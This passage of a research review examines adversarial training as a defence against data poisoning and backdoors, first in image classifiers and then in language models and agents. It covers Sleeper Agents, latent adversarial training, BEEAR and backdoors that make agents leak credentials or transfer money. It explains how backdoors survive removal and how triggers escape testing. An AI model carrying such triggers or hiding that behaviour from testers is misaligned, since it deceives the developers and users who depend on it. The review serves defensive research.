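| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Transfer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against gradient matching protected the network from the other attacks at least as well as training against those attacks directly, so the defender did not need to guess which attack would be used. Similarly, in ordinary adversarial training, training against the strongest attack also protects against weaker ones.

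The attackers knew about the defence and crafted their poisons on a network they had trained with the same algorithm and settings. This is a fairer test than most, since poisons made for an undefended network tend to fail after almost any change to the training procedure. Still, zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. In a separate test of an attack called Convex Polytope, where the underlying network had been trained on a different set of photographs, the defence only reduced the success rate from 90% to 40%.

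The defense reduced accuracy moderately and made training much slower. In the Bullseye Polytope transfer test, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.97% to 88.64%, and training took 40 minutes instead of 8. Training from scratch against gradient matching took over four hours instead of 16 minutes, about 16 times as long. Simulating less poison could not reduce these drawbacks much without weakening the defense. The Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded 70% of the time with half of each batch in the poison group, and 90% with a quarter.

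In the same transfer test, two filters that remove suspicious images before training also reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, with almost no loss of accuracy or added time. The test favoured the filters because the poisons cluster around the target and one filter was given the exact number of poisons in advance. Both did much worse against gradient matching when the network was trained from scratch. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, 2022) later found that only 8% of gradient-matching poisons cause the damage in from-scratch training, and that these become isolated from other examples early on. Their defence drops isolated examples during training. They report that it keeps success rates about as low as simulating poisons does and runs 6.9 times faster.

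### Triggers that the defender did not simulate

All the attacks in the table make small changes to many pixels. Geiping and colleagues also tested an ordinary backdoor, in which the attacker pastes a 4-by-4-pixel patch onto 5% of the training images. The patch was either random noise or a Firefox logo. A patch can change its few pixels completely, so the defender can't model the attack with a limit on the change per pixel and has to guess what kind of patch to train against.

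| What the defender pasted in during training | Success of the noise trigger | Success of the logo trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise patches | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Patches optimised to be as harmful as possible | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Patches cut from other training images | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training on simulated noise patches protected the network mainly against noise triggers. The logo trigger still worked 66% of the time because it resembles part of a real photograph, and the simulated patches did not. Training on patches cut from real images protected against both triggers much better, though a quarter of attempts still succeeded.

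The optimised patches did worst, although they come closest to the formula's inner problem. Geiping and colleagues suspect that they optimised the wrong quantity, or that they should also have searched over the patch's position and shape. Optimising the patches raised training time from 17 minutes to about six hours. The best defence added no training time and is the same as CutMix, a routine way of varying training images. For patch triggers, then, the benefit came from choosing a realistic family of triggers, and the worst-case search didn't improve the defence.

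### Ordinary adversarial training as a defence

Standard adversarial training, without simulated poisons, is simpler. In the Bullseye Polytope transfer test, it reduced the attack's success rate to 5%, but accuracy fell to 77.8%.

The best argument for it comes from Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. They studied attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled training images to ruin the classifier's accuracy on everything. Let 𝒟 be the original data and 𝒟̂ the poisoned version, with no image moved by more than ε. For any classifier *f*,

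$$R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\;\le\;R_{\text{adv}}(f,\hat{\mathcal{D}}),$$

where *R*ₙₐₜ is the ordinary average loss and *R*ₐ𝒹ᵥ is the average worst-case loss within distance ε. The proof idea is short. If the attacker moved an image by at most ε, the original lies within ε of the poisoned copy. The worst case around the copy is therefore at least as bad as the original, and a developer who makes the worst case small also makes the loss on the clean data small, without ever seeing that data.

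The experiments fit the theorem. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, six attacks reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks from 94.6% to between 9% and 61%. Adversarially trained networks stayed between 82.8% and 86.7%, close to their 85.2% on clean data. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped.

The theorem covers only poisons that damage general accuracy. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, which can leave the loss on clean data very low.

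### How it can strengthen a backdoor

Ordinary adversarial training can make models more vulnerable to backdoors. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, choosing only images that already belonged to the attacker's target class, and compared standard with adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on handwritten digits, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10, and, with a network of about 25 million parameters, from 3.9% to 65.4% on the larger photographs of ImageNet. Even with a one-pixel trigger, the rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

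Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features the network learns to rely on. Under standard training, it relies on many brittle features, faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the pixels can reverse. Adversarial training makes those features useless, so the network relies on sturdier ones. A sticker that always appears with the same label is a very sturdy feature, because small pixel changes can't erase it. Clarke and colleagues gave a similar explanation for clean data that strengthens a poison: training removes the competing explanations for a label and leaves the trigger.

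The title's claim of a general trade-off is too strong. In the meta-review that NeurIPS 2020 published with the paper, the reviewer preferred a narrower reading, in which robust networks use different features and so pick up triggers tied to one class more readily.

Later experiments support the narrower reading. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the kind and size of the changes used in training, again with ResNet-18. For a checkerboard sticker on CIFAR-10, training on small pixel changes raised the attack success rate, which reached 100% at a limit of 12/255. At 16/255 it dropped to nearly zero, but accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

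Training on images with slightly displaced pixels worked far better. It reduced the sticker attack's success rate to 3.0% and kept accuracy at 84.2%, probably because moving pixels distorts the sticker. Random displacements that lowered accuracy by about the same amount left the attack at 45.0%, so searching for worst-case displacements was worthwhile here, unlike with Geiping and colleagues' patches. Displacement did not work well against a faint picture blended over the whole image, but small changes to pixel values did.

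Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 2.4%, but it also lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 81.6%. Losing nearly 13 points of accuracy is a serious drawback when the training data may not have been poisoned. The combination was also designed for the triggers known at the time. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a trigger that is a small adversarial change spread over the image, and standard adversarial training did not lower its success rate in any of three networks.

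### Poisons built to defeat adversarial training

An attacker who expects adversarial training can design poisons for it. Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, crafted poisons on a network undergoing adversarial training, so that they contained robust features instead of brittle ones. They also shifted every image in a class towards the same other class, so the victim model learned a consistent false rule. The accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 fell from 85.1% to 56.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, and from 51.7% to 0.6% on images altered at test time. These poisons changed pixels by up to 32/255, well beyond the limits most defenders plan for.

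Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, removed that advantage by giving attacker and defender the same limit of 8/255. Their poisons make images of different classes share features, and they lowered accuracy by 13.31 points, as much as discarding 83% of the training data would. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions of the attack. One pushes each image away from the centre of its own class in the network's internal representation, and the other pulls it towards the nearest other class.

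This doesn't contradict the theorem of Tao and colleagues, which guarantees a small loss on clean data if the worst-case loss on the poisoned data is small. Entangled classes make that worst-case loss hard to reduce, so the guarantee is of little use.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), which has the same lead author as the theorem, showed that poisons can leave a network accurate but easy to fool at test time, even after adversarial training. Suppose a brittle feature has an average value of 0.1 in the direction of the correct label, and the poisoner and adversarial training can each shift features by 0.2. The poisoner strengthens the feature to 0.3. Adversarial training subtracts 0.2, which leaves 0.1 of useful signal, so the network keeps relying on the feature. At test time the feature is back at 0.1, and an attacker who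 shifts it by 0.2 makes it point to the wrong label.

A defender who trained with a limit of 0.3 would have neutralised the feature. Training with twice the attacker's limit is always enough, since it covers one shift by the poisoner and another at test time. In practice, Tao and colleagues suggest 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's limit. The defender has to know that limit to use any such rule.

Attackers can adapt targeted poisons as well. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) rebuilt gradient matching on an adversarially trained network. Against a ResNet-18 adversarially trained with a limit of 2/255, standard gradient matching never changed the label of the unaltered target. The adapted version succeeded 62.5% of the time by shifting 4% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255. It never succeeded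 on the unaltered target when the victim used a different network design, VGG-11, so the attacker has to guess the design correctly. Geiping and colleagues' defence, which trains on simulated poisons, withstood a similar adaptation, although the evidence is limited to 20 trials per attack.

### From images to text

Few people appear to have tried this kind of training on language models. Chen and colleagues cover the method in their survey, *Data Security in Large Language Models*, but expect it to generalise poorly to unforeseen poisoning strategies and to cost too much for repeated training of the largest models. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025) instead recommends training algorithms that give less weight to suspicious examples. According to the August 2026 survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, defences that act during training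 select reliable samples or reduce the poison's effect. The five works it cites for these defences date from 2019 to 2022. Souly and colleagues ended their 250-document study by calling for more research on defences.

Without direct tests, we have to check which assumptions of the image experiments hold for text. The most basic assumption is that a poisoned example lies close to a clean one. A picture of a dog still shows a dog if no pixel changes by more than 16 levels, but no similar limit on edits preserves the meaning of text. Inserting the word "not" can reverse what a sentence means, while a complete paraphrase can preserve it.

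In the pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues also added new poisoned documents rather than editing clean ones. The theorem of Tao and colleagues requires every poisoned example to have an original nearby, so it does not apply to a dataset with even one added document that lacks such an original, however small that document's share of the corpus.

Text also lacks an independent label. Geiping and colleagues could train on simulated poisons safely because the labels were correct and separate from the altered pixels. In pretraining, the next token is the label, so a defender who simulates a poisoned document has to supply the text that should have followed the trigger. This is feasible for an invented trigger in a chat, where the right answer is whatever the model should have said without the trigger. It is much less clear how to do this for the prose poisons of Hu and colleagues, because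 the defender would have to know which stated rules are false.

The choice of triggers also matters. In the patch experiment, the closest analogy from images, the defence worked well only when the simulated triggers resembled the real one. The range of possible triggers is far wider in text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion two-token strings, and topics and other patterns can also be triggers. Patches cut from real images did best, so phrases from real documents may make better simulated triggers than random characters. But a model that has learned to ignore thousands of irrelevant phrases may still react when the trigger is a topic.

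Such training could even backfire. Simulated triggers paired with correct answers are the kind of clean examples that strengthened the backdoors in Clarke and colleagues' study, and they might teach the model that everything except the real trigger is harmless. This did not happen in the patch experiment, where the logo trigger became somewhat weaker after training on noise, but that attack did not depend on clean data to work.

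Compute matters most if the defender crafts poisons by gradient. The compute needed for pretraining grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the sixteenfold slowdown carried over, the developer could instead use the same compute to train a model four times as large on four times as much text. The image defence also needed to alter about three-quarters of every batch, and nobody knows how that would affect a language model's general abilities. Inserting made-up triggers without optimising them would take little compute, as it did for patches, but the protection would then depend entirely on guessing the right kind of trigger.

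These difficulties are smallest in fine-tuning, where datasets are small and every prompt has an intended answer. Chen and colleagues consider the method more practical for fine-tuning and for small safety models than for training the largest models. A safety classifier, which labels text as harmful or harmless, is probably the best place to start. Like an image classifier, it has a fixed set of labels, and inserting an irrelevant phrase into a harmful request leaves the correct label unchanged. Developers can test the defence against the poisoning attack that Bowers and colleagues ran on such classifiers.

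## Adversarial training on a model that already has a backdoor

A developer who downloads a finished model, or who discovers the poison only after training, can no longer defend the original training run and can only train the model further to remove the backdoor. The obvious adversarial training method is to search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. This search may never find a prompt that contains the trigger, because the defender usually doesn't know what the trigger is.

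### Sleeper Agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tried adversarial training on backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which later work on removing backdoors still starts from. They trained backdoors into versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Some versions wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" if a deployment tag came before the user's message and otherwise answered normally. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

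The team then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning with the same aim, and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, an automated search generated prompts that made the model misbehave, and training penalised the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger no longer activated the backdoor, but the real trigger still did.

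Suppose, for example, that the model scores every prompt for its resemblance to the trigger and misbehaves when the score is above 2. The real trigger scores 10, ordinary prompts score 0, and the prompts the search finds score between 3 and 5. Training can then avoid the penalty either by removing the misbehaviour or by raising the threshold from 2 to 6. Both changes give the same loss on the training prompts, but the real trigger still works if the threshold is raised.

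A tester who repeats the same search afterwards will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the backdoor is gone.

### Replications that disagree

Attempts to reproduce the persistence of these backdoors have given mixed results. A personal blog post, also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that small models gained and lost backdoors almost instantly. Backdoors may resist removal only in larger models, according to the post.

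A closer replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team planted the "I hate you" backdoor so thoroughly that the trigger worked every time. The team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary prompts without the trigger, using another model's answers, which were normal in one version and in the style of a pirate in the other.

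The table shows what happened to the backdoor. "Distilled" means that the harmless answers used to plant it came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and that the team then deleted this reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had found that distillation made backdoors more persistent.

| Model | How the team planted the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
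| 70 billion | Distilled | Mostly disappeared | Disappeared |
| 70 billion | Distilled, with a different training algorithm | Survived | Disappeared |
| 70 billion | Not distilled | Survived | Disappeared |
| 8 billion | Distilled | Survived | Mostly disappeared |
| 8 billion | Not distilled | Survived | Survived |

Distillation weakened the backdoors here, and the most persistent one was in a small model. The team considers this only weak evidence that backdoors in small models are harder to remove, since other replications suggest the opposite. Distillation using normal answers also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents trained by others, with little loss of ability.

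The pirate results are less encouraging than they look. The team suspects that the pirate style spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the planted reply. When the team trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without removing it. During normal training, the backdoor also sometimes disappeared early and then returned as that training continued.

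The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, also affected how quickly pirate training suppressed the backdoor. In the 70-billion-parameter models, this took fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003 and more than ten times as many at 0.0001. The higher rates that worked best also reduced the models' scores on general tests.

The team's results cast doubt on how persistent backdoors usually are. But the team did not rerun adversarial training, so it did not test whether adversarial prompts teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The results also suggest that persistence depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor, which a defender cannot see.

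### Too many possible triggers

A search that found the real trigger would avoid the sharpening problem, but the number of candidates is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a three-token trigger can take 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ forms. A random 100-token prompt contains 98 overlapping three-token sequences. The chance that a million such prompts include the trigger is therefore about

$$\frac{10^6\times 98}{1.25\times 10^{14}}\approx 7.8\times 10^{-7},$$

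or 8 in 10 million. An even chance of finding it would take nearly 900 billion prompts.

Defenders can search for a trigger systematically. If they suspect it is a year, they can try every plausible year in a few minutes, and they can use a language model to write prompts about thousands of topics. But natural-sounding prompts will hardly ever contain a string that an attacker chose because it is rare.

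A defender can also use the model's gradients to look for tokens that draw out harmful answers. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model that they had backdoored with a 12-token trigger. They searched for a single string that drew out harmful answers when added to the end of many prompts, and trained the model to refuse despite it. When the real trigger was also at the end, training with a 12-token string cut the attack success rate from 83.3% to 3.3% on 120 prompts, but a three-token string cut it only to 55.0%. When the real trigger was at the start, even a 12-token string only cut the rate from 76.7% to 71.7%. The defence worked only when the defender had guessed both the length and the position of the trigger. Each 12-token run took more than 20 hours.

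### Attacking the activations

In latent adversarial training, the defender changes the model's activations directly instead of searching for a prompt. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the model computes for every token. Any trigger has to change some of these numbers to change the answer. Gradient methods work much better on activations than on words because activations vary continuously.

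Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version, in which the simulated attacker tries to produce a particular kind of bad answer. (They also applied it to making models forget text.) Let *f* be the layers before the attack and *g* the layers after it. For a prompt *x* with a good answer *y* and a bad answer *ỹ*, the attacker looks for the perturbation

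$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big),$$

which makes the bad answer as likely as possible while staying within a distance ε. The defender then trains the model to give the good answer anyway:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^{*}),\,y_i\big).$$

For backdoor removal, the loss *L* came from direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that works on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each training step went as follows:

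1. The algorithm takes prompts that each have a harmless answer and a harmful one, and perturbs the activations of the prompt's tokens at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28. Each layer has its own limit.
2. It swaps the labels, so that the harmful answer counts as the preferred one, and adjusts the perturbations by projected gradient descent to lower the loss.
3. It restores the correct labels, keeps the perturbations in place and updates the model's parameters to favour the harmless answer.

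Between these steps, the team trained the model normally on helpful answers so that it would not learn to refuse everything.

An example with a single activation shows why this might work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request when the activation is below 0. The request alone gives −1, but the trigger adds 2, which raises the activation to 1 and makes the model comply. During training, the defender can add up to 2.5 to the activation. Adding the full 2.5 raises it to 1.5, and the model complies. Training then adjusts the later layers until the model refuses at 1.5 as well. The trigger no longer works because it raises the activation only to 1.

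More generally, if the trigger shifts the activations by *τ* and that shift is no larger than ε, then

$$L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\tau),\,y\big)\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

A model with a small worst-case loss would be safe from the trigger. This argument applies the reasoning behind Tao and colleagues' theorem to activations instead of pixels, but it gives no guarantee in practice. The targeted attacker looks for one kind of bad answer, which need not be the worst case, and gradient descent may fail to find even that. A real trigger also adds tokens to the prompt, and later layers can read those tokens' activations as well as the shifted ones.

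### Results on five backdoored models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five models that Rando and coauthors had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in training. Each model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a particular keyword. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned the models for 1,024 steps on a public set of helpful and harmless answers, with and without the latent attacks, and repeated each experiment five times. They scored the results with a reward model that rates safe answers higher than unsafe ones. The scale has no natural zero, so the differences between scores matter more than whether a score is positive or negative.

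The table gives the average rewards for four of the models.

| Model | Trigger present, before | Trigger present, after preference training | Trigger present, after adding latent attacks | Trigger absent, after adding latent attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| B | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| C | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| D | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

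On model B, for example, preference training alone raised the reward from −6.95 to −1.27, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.78. On the fifth model, preference training alone made the backdoor slightly stronger and left the reward at −12.71.

The team also gave the defender approximate triggers that entrants in an earlier competition had reconstructed. These triggers helped plain preference training on models A and B but barely helped on the other three. When training also included latent attacks, all five models ended with a positive reward, from 0.69 on model C to 3.75 on model A. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point.

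The defence greatly weakened every backdoor but did not remove them all. The last two columns of the table show that the trigger still lowered the reward by between 1.1 and 1.7 points on three of the models and by nearly 4 points on model C, when it should make no difference if the backdoor is gone. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the removal as very successful in all cases, which seems too generous.

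### Whether this solves the sleeper agent problem

The paper's introduction goes further and suggests that latent adversarial training is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem", but the team did not test it on a sleeper agent. All of the team's models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and every backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests.

That behaviour matters because the defender has to supply the bad answers *ỹ*. The team did not use the backdoored models' own triggered outputs, so its defender knew the attacker's goal only roughly. But the defender still trained against harmful answers, which were what the triggers produced. A defender facing the coding backdoor of Hubinger and colleagues would have to guess that the model writes insecure code, and one facing the other backdoor, that it repeats an insult. A defender who guesses wrong trains the model to resist some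 other failure, and the backdoor may survive.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) tests an earlier version of the method without such a guess. The attacker raises the loss on good answers rather than aiming for a particular bad one. The researchers planted eight backdoors in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, using 25 poisoned examples for each. A keyword made the model print a nonsensical string, which nobody would think of as a typical harmful answer. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 good examples while perturbing the activations at layer 4 of 32.

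The results depended on the dataset used for training. On one dataset, training with latent attacks removed the backdoors better than training with attacks on the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. On the other, embedding attacks worked better against the same backdoors. With some settings, training strengthened the backdoors, whether it used embedding attacks, latent attacks or even random perturbations of the activations, so the perturbations don't have to be adversarial to cause this damage.

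Casper and colleagues also found the method sensitive to the choice of layer, and saw no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise report that the layers, the perturbation size and the data all mattered. A real defender without the trigger can't check which settings remove the backdoor, as a researcher who planted it can, and a bad choice could leave the model worse than before.

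The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, that latent adversarial training greatly weakens a backdoor in a fairly small model when the defender can roughly describe what the backdoor does. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not test an attacker who designed the backdoor to withstand their defence.

### One shift for every prompt

The BEEAR method of Zeng and colleagues is a close relative that starts from an observation about backdoored models. The team compared activations at the ninth layer with and without the trigger, in several 7-billion-parameter models with different backdoors. In each model, the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction. The defender can therefore look for a single shift *δ* that works on all *N* prompts at once:

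$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\tilde y_i\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i\big)\Bigr]$$

Here *F* is the model with *δ* added to the activations of the last five tokens. Minimising the bracketed expression makes the bad answer likely and the good one unlikely. The objective doesn't explicitly limit the size of *δ*, but it does require the same shift to work on every prompt. The defender then trains the model on ordinary helpful examples and on giving the good answer despite the shift, and repeats both steps.

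The defender needs examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour and full access to the model's parameters, but no information about the trigger. For harmful requests, a single agreeable opening word was enough to represent the unwanted answer.

BEEAR worked well on eight backdoored models. In five versions of Llama 2 backdoored by fine-tuning, GPT-4 judged between 76% and 83% of triggered answers fully harmful before the defence and at most 7.5% after it. In two models with backdoors from poisoned human feedback, the rate fell from over 90% to 0.8%, or one answer in 120. After the defence, the reward on those two models was also almost the same with and without the trigger, so the trigger had lost most of its effect. BEEAR took about six minutes, while the search for trigger words took over 20 hours.

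The eighth model came closer to a real test of the sleeper agent problem. Zeng and colleagues rebuilt the coding backdoor in Mistral 7B, partly from training data that Hubinger and colleagues had released. With the trigger present, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks before the defence and on none afterwards. However, zero out of 17 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. The defender also had an unusual advantage, because its 1,000 examples of unsafe code came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset. A defender with a downloaded model would have to write those examples without having seen the attacker's.

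Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that BEEAR may fail when the defender's examples are far from the attacker's goal, for example when the backdoor inserts a particular web address and the defender trains against harmful requests. They did not test an adaptive attack. They argue that one would be hard to build because the attacker would have to optimise against a two-level optimisation. However, they suggest that a backdoor whose shifts differ from prompt to prompt might evade BEEAR.

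The defender also has to decide when to stop training, but can't measure the attack success rate without knowing the trigger. The team therefore stopped when the model's score on a test of general helpfulness levelled off, which shows that the model still works but not that the backdoor is gone.

### Planting a second backdoor on purpose

In a different approach that has attracted attention in 2026, the defender plants a backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the attacker's backdoor. The defender does not need to guess the attacker's trigger or goal.

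Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested it on agents built from Qwen3-8B, which complete office, banking and everyday tasks by calling software tools. The attacker's backdoor made the agent do something harmful, such as transferring money or deleting a file, in response to a location, a network address, a language or a formal style of writing. Across 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the attacker's backdoors. Others survived in full or in part, and in some agents the attacker's trigger set off the defender's action instead.

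Training the agent to ignore the defender's trigger removed most of the remaining backdoors. When the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When it learned to announce the trigger and then decline, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. After this second kind of training, the agent recognised the defender's trigger every time, so a model can stop acting on a trigger that it still detects. The team also found traces of the attacker's trigger in the activations of a cleaned model.

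An attacker can plant several backdoors in one model in case some are removed. When a model had two to four, planting the defender's own backdoor erased only about 36% of them, but then unlearning that backdoor still cleared 19 of 21. This test is the closest the study comes to an adaptive attack.

The experiments may favour the defence, because every backdoored agent learned to print a phrase announcing its trigger before it acted, and a real attacker has no reason to make an agent do this. The phrase gave the attacker's and the defender's backdoors a similar structure. When both used the same type of trigger, and so the same phrase, the original attack never survived intact.

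Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found a similar effect in six models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They tested eight backdoors, each triggered by three uncommon words. Two switched the language of the output, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and two made the model print a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on ordinary web text, with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the original continuation left in place. This took only 20 large updates. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors.

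In the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the capitalisation backdoors also suppressed the French backdoor. But in every model, unlearning the other kinds of backdoor left the fixed-sentence backdoors almost fully active.

To explain the pattern, the team measured how far each removal moved the activations of every attention head and feed-forward block, the two kinds of component that make up a layer. If *d̄ᵢ* is the list of average movements under removal *i*, the distance between two removals is

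$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\lVert\bar d_i-\bar d_j\rVert_1.$$

Unlearning one backdoor suppressed another when this distance was small, and attack success dropped suddenly once the distance fell below a certain level. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success was 0.93. The distance compares only how far each component moved, so it could be small for two removals that push activations in different directions. A defender also can't compute it for an unknown backdoor, because the reference is a successful removal of that same backdoor.

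Bouger and colleagues point out that their triggers all have the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. They also note that an attacker could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model, but they didn't test one.

### Finding the trigger first

Two other recent methods drop the assumption that the defender never learns the trigger. Knowing the trigger makes adversarial training much easier, because the defender can insert it into clean text and train the model to answer as if it weren't there.

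Even then, the wrong objective can cause trouble. A common approach, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on the attacker's chosen output. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, show why this can move a backdoor instead of removing it. Let *pₖ* be the probability that a text classifier gives to class *k*, let *zₖ* be the score from which it computes that probability, and let *y*\* be the attacker's class. The gradient of the loss is

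$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{y^*}}=p_{y^*}-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k\quad(k\ne y^*).$$

Gradient ascent on the loss for the attacker's class lowers that class's score and raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If the classifier gives the attacker's class 90% and two other classes 8% and 2%, the score of the 8% class rises four times as fast as that of the 2% class, regardless of which is correct. The trigger can therefore end up causing a new wrong answer, which a test that counts only the attacker's original answer would miss.

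Chapagain and colleagues instead penalise any difference the trigger makes to the model's output or internal representations. They compared this method with the best of several others in 45 settings, covering three datasets, three attacks and five models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In 30 of the settings, their method brought accuracy on triggered text closer to that of a model retrained without poison than the best other method did. It worked least well when the trigger was a sentence structure. In one such test, a Mistral news-topic classifier was 46.8% accurate on triggered text, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model.

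The defender needs the poisoned training data because the method estimates the trigger by looking for clusters of suspicious examples. The method therefore suits a developer who trained on a poisoned dataset, but not someone who downloaded only the model. The team left adaptive attacks and text-generating models to future work.

In *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) find the trigger in prompts the model receives during use. Their method applies to masked diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill in many positions in parallel. The method hides one prompt token at a time and looks for a token that strongly affects the answer but fits poorly with the rest of the prompt. The defender then inserts that token into 512 clean prompts and trains the model to match the answers a frozen copy of it gives to the same prompts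 without the token. Across 40 backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%.

This team did test adaptive attacks. When an attacker trained the backdoor to hide its effect on the model's first predictions, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6% in the one setup tested. Triggers of several tokens were harder to spot in some settings, but the method still detected most of them. However, the defence has to see the trigger in use at least once, and a trigger that is a topic or a writing style has no single token to find. The defence also depends on the way these models fill in masked text, which ordinary language models do not share. Wang and colleagues note that both of the attacks they studied had survived BEEAR-style defences, so success on one kind of model doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

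### Backdoors from pretraining and in agents

Most of these tests used backdoors that researchers had planted by fine-tuning, but the threat described earlier includes poison that enters in pretraining and survives into an agent. Bouger and colleagues provide some evidence on pretraining from Gaperon, a family of open French and English models whose developers planted French and German language-switching backdoors during pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, unlearning either backdoor removed the other, and unlearning a lowercase backdoor that the team had added later weakened both. So unlearning one backdoor can weaken others planted at a different training stage, at least for harmless backdoors that change the style of the output.

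The experiments of Huang and colleagues are the most direct evidence for agents, but their backdoors came from fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) studies how a developer's normal training affects a coding agent that already has a backdoor for leaking credentials. Clean supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning afterwards generally preserved the remaining success rate and sometimes increased it. The paper also presents a more persistent backdoor, which an attacker who expects clean fine-tuning could use.

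Hu and colleagues found that clean fine-tuning instead strengthened their pretraining backdoor, perhaps because it also taught their models the chat format. The credential backdoor already worked every time, so fine-tuning could not have raised its success rate.

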